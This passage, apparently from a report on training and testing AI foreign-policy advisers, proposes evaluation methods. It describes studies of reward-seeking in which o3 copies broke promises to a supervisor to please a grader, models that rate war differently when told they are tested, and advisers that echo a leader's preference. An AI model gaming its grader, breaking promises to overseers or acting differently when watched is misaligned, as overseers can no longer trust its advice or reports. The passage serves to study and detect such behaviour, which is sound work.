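A model can also learn a simple rule instead of learning to judge evidence. Suppose six training episodes involve a dictator who demands territory, and war follows in five. A model that predicts an 83% chance of war whenever a dictator demands territory will average a Brier score of 0.139 on these episodes, much better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%, without reading anything about the armies. Foreknowledge strengthens such habits, because training also rewards a model for half-remembering how an episode ended.

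People make similar mistakes. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. Details that had no bearing on the decision but recalled Munich or Vietnam influenced what the students recommended. In the same set of studies, sportswriters and football coaches gave invented college players higher ratings when the description irrelevantly compared them with a professional.

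Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, draws on interviews and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to reason about decisions, not only to justify them in public. Khong explains the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965 through analogies to Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Officials usually cited Munich as a reason to stand firm and Dien Bien Phu as a warning to stay out. Because the Vietnam War ended badly for the United States, outcome-based training on the 1965 decisions would favour answers that mentioned Dien Bien Phu. The model might then apply that analogy to every distant war.

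The best protection is probably to train on episodes that look alike but ended differently, such as the American interventions in Korea in 1950 and Vietnam in 1965. The process score can also require the adviser to name an important difference whenever it relies on an analogy, as May and Neustadt advised officials to do.

#### Learning to please the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other set these roles were reversed.

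The copies then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the figures don't describe the public version of o3, which did have safety training.

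More training examples may not fix this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward can earn the same reward as one that aims to do what its developers intended. An adviser could learn, for instance, that the person or model assigning its process scores favors caution, and recommend caution for that reason. It has less opportunity to do this with Brier scores, which is another reason to use both kinds of score.

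A developer could adapt the experiment to test for this problem by training two copies of the adviser on invented documents. One copy would learn that graders favour restraint while the government wants the course with the lowest expected cost, and the other would learn the reverse. If the two copies then give very different advice on the same case, the adviser is following the grader. Telling the adviser in a prompt what the grader likes is less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test.

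### What the CSIS benchmark measures

The best-known test of models on foreign policy is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from CSIS and the company Scale AI. It uses 400 invented scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible answers. Swapping in different countries produced 66,473 questions. The researchers say the test has no correct answers to compare with, because the right choice in foreign policy often depends on what a government wants. The test therefore doesn't show whether an adviser gives good advice.

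The benchmark measures which policy choices a model tends to favor. In one example from CSIS's results page, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force in about 17% of the two-option escalation scenarios, and a small Llama 3.1 model did so in about 45%. Both models were more likely to recommend escalation to France and the United Kingdom than to the other countries in the example.

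Neither rate is better in itself, because a model can choose force as often as it should and still choose it in the wrong scenarios. Suppose force was the right choice in 30% of the scenarios. A model that chose force in 30% of them could be right every time, or it could choose force only where force was wrong, and so be wrong in 60% of the scenarios.

A developer can run the benchmark before and after training to detect changes in the model's advice. A large rise in how often the model recommends force would be a reason to look for an imbalance in the episodes. Differences in its advice to different countries need more careful interpretation, because France and China, for example, have different allies and weapons, and good advice to one may be bad advice to the other.

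### A proposed test plan

The plan below is a proposal. Most of its parts have precedents, but no published study appears to have applied them together to a policy adviser.

#### Which decisions to hold back

Besides keeping all the cases from one episode together, the developer should separate the episodes by era. A random split could put the Berlin crisis of 1961 in training and the Cuban crisis of 1962 in the test, with Kennedy and Khrushchev in both. *Forecast-Dojo* trained on events that began and ended before March 2026, tested on events that began and ended in the following three months, and dropped any event that crossed the boundary. For historical decisions, a developer might train on crises up to 1975 and test on those from 1976 to 1991.

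Testing the adviser on a separate era shows whether the lessons carry over to new circumstances, but the model may already know the outcomes because it has read about both eras. The final test should therefore use decisions made after the training cutoff. The developer should save the adviser's answers before the outcomes are known, and give the same cases to the model from before it was trained on the episodes, for comparison.

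Such a small test will be imprecise. With 1,265 questions, the 95% margin of error on the 2025 experiment's score was about ±0.012. With 50 questions of the same kind, it would be about ±0.06, which is larger than most of the gains from training. A test of that size can still reveal a bad adviser. Comparing two advisers on the same questions narrows the margin, but not enough to show that one good adviser is slightly better than another.

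#### Details that should not matter

The developer can test whether an adviser reacts to superficial cues by changing the cues and keeping the facts the same. Yang (2026) did this in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, giving four AI agents identical invented data and asking whether an attacker had more than a 50% chance of decisive success. The labels described the attack as China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or an unnamed state against an island. Yang had asked the agents beforehand which of these attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

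The true probability was 58% in every version, but the agents generally gave Turkey better odds than China, in line with their earlier opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers hardly changed. The effect was strongest in a medical task. GLM-5.2 concluded that an exposure caused cancer in every run when it was labeled alcohol, and in 12% of runs when it was labeled a COVID-19 vaccine. After Yang specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46%. Precise questions in the case file should therefore help, but may not be enough.

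Some of this behaviour is reasonable, as Yang acknowledges. Someone who knows about Taiwan and Cyprus has grounds for treating the two attacks differently. The test of an adviser should therefore change only details that could not justify different advice. For example, two versions of an invented crisis could differ only in whether the city hosting the talks and the code name of the military plan are German or Vietnamese. Because a model's answers vary even when nothing is changed, the developer should run each version perhaps 20 times and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

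The developer also needs the altered case files described earlier, because an adviser that gives the same answer to every case would pass the cue test.

The prompts should not tell the model that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Without that sentence, the probability of success affected the ratings of 17 models more than any other factor. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models.

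#### A leader with a favourite option

The developer can give the adviser three versions of each case: the leader states no preference, favours an air strike, or favours a blockade. Suppose the adviser recommends the strike in 30% of runs when the leader states no preference, 65% when the leader favours the strike, and 20% when the leader favours the blockade. The leader's opinion alone then changes how often the adviser recommends the strike by up to 45 percentage points. An adviser that tends to recommend against the leader's preference also fails the test.

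The leader in these cases should favour an option without giving new reasons or describing new consequences, because those may justify a different recommendation. For example, the adviser may have to change its recommendation if a president says that losing Berlin would be ten times worse than it assumed. The adviser's probability estimates need a separate check. Kennedy's preferred response did not affect whether the missiles in Cuba were ready to fire on a given day, so the adviser should give the same probability that they were ready in all three versions.

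#### Shuffled outcomes

The last test shows whether the adviser learned anything from history. The developer trains a second copy of the model on the same case files, but randomly shuffles the outcomes between episodes. This copy can still learn the answer format and how often each kind of event happens, but not which evidence points to which outcome.

Suppose the events happen 30% of the time. The untrained model scores 0.25 on new episodes. The shuffled copy learns to predict 30% every time and scores 0.21, and the real adviser scores 0.18. More than half of the adviser's improvement comes from learning the average rate, and only the last 0.03 comes from using the case files. With so few episodes, one lucky shuffle could distort the result, so the developer should repeat the test with several different shuffles. The test is worth running because, in an earlier example, random rewards raised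 a model's mathematics score.
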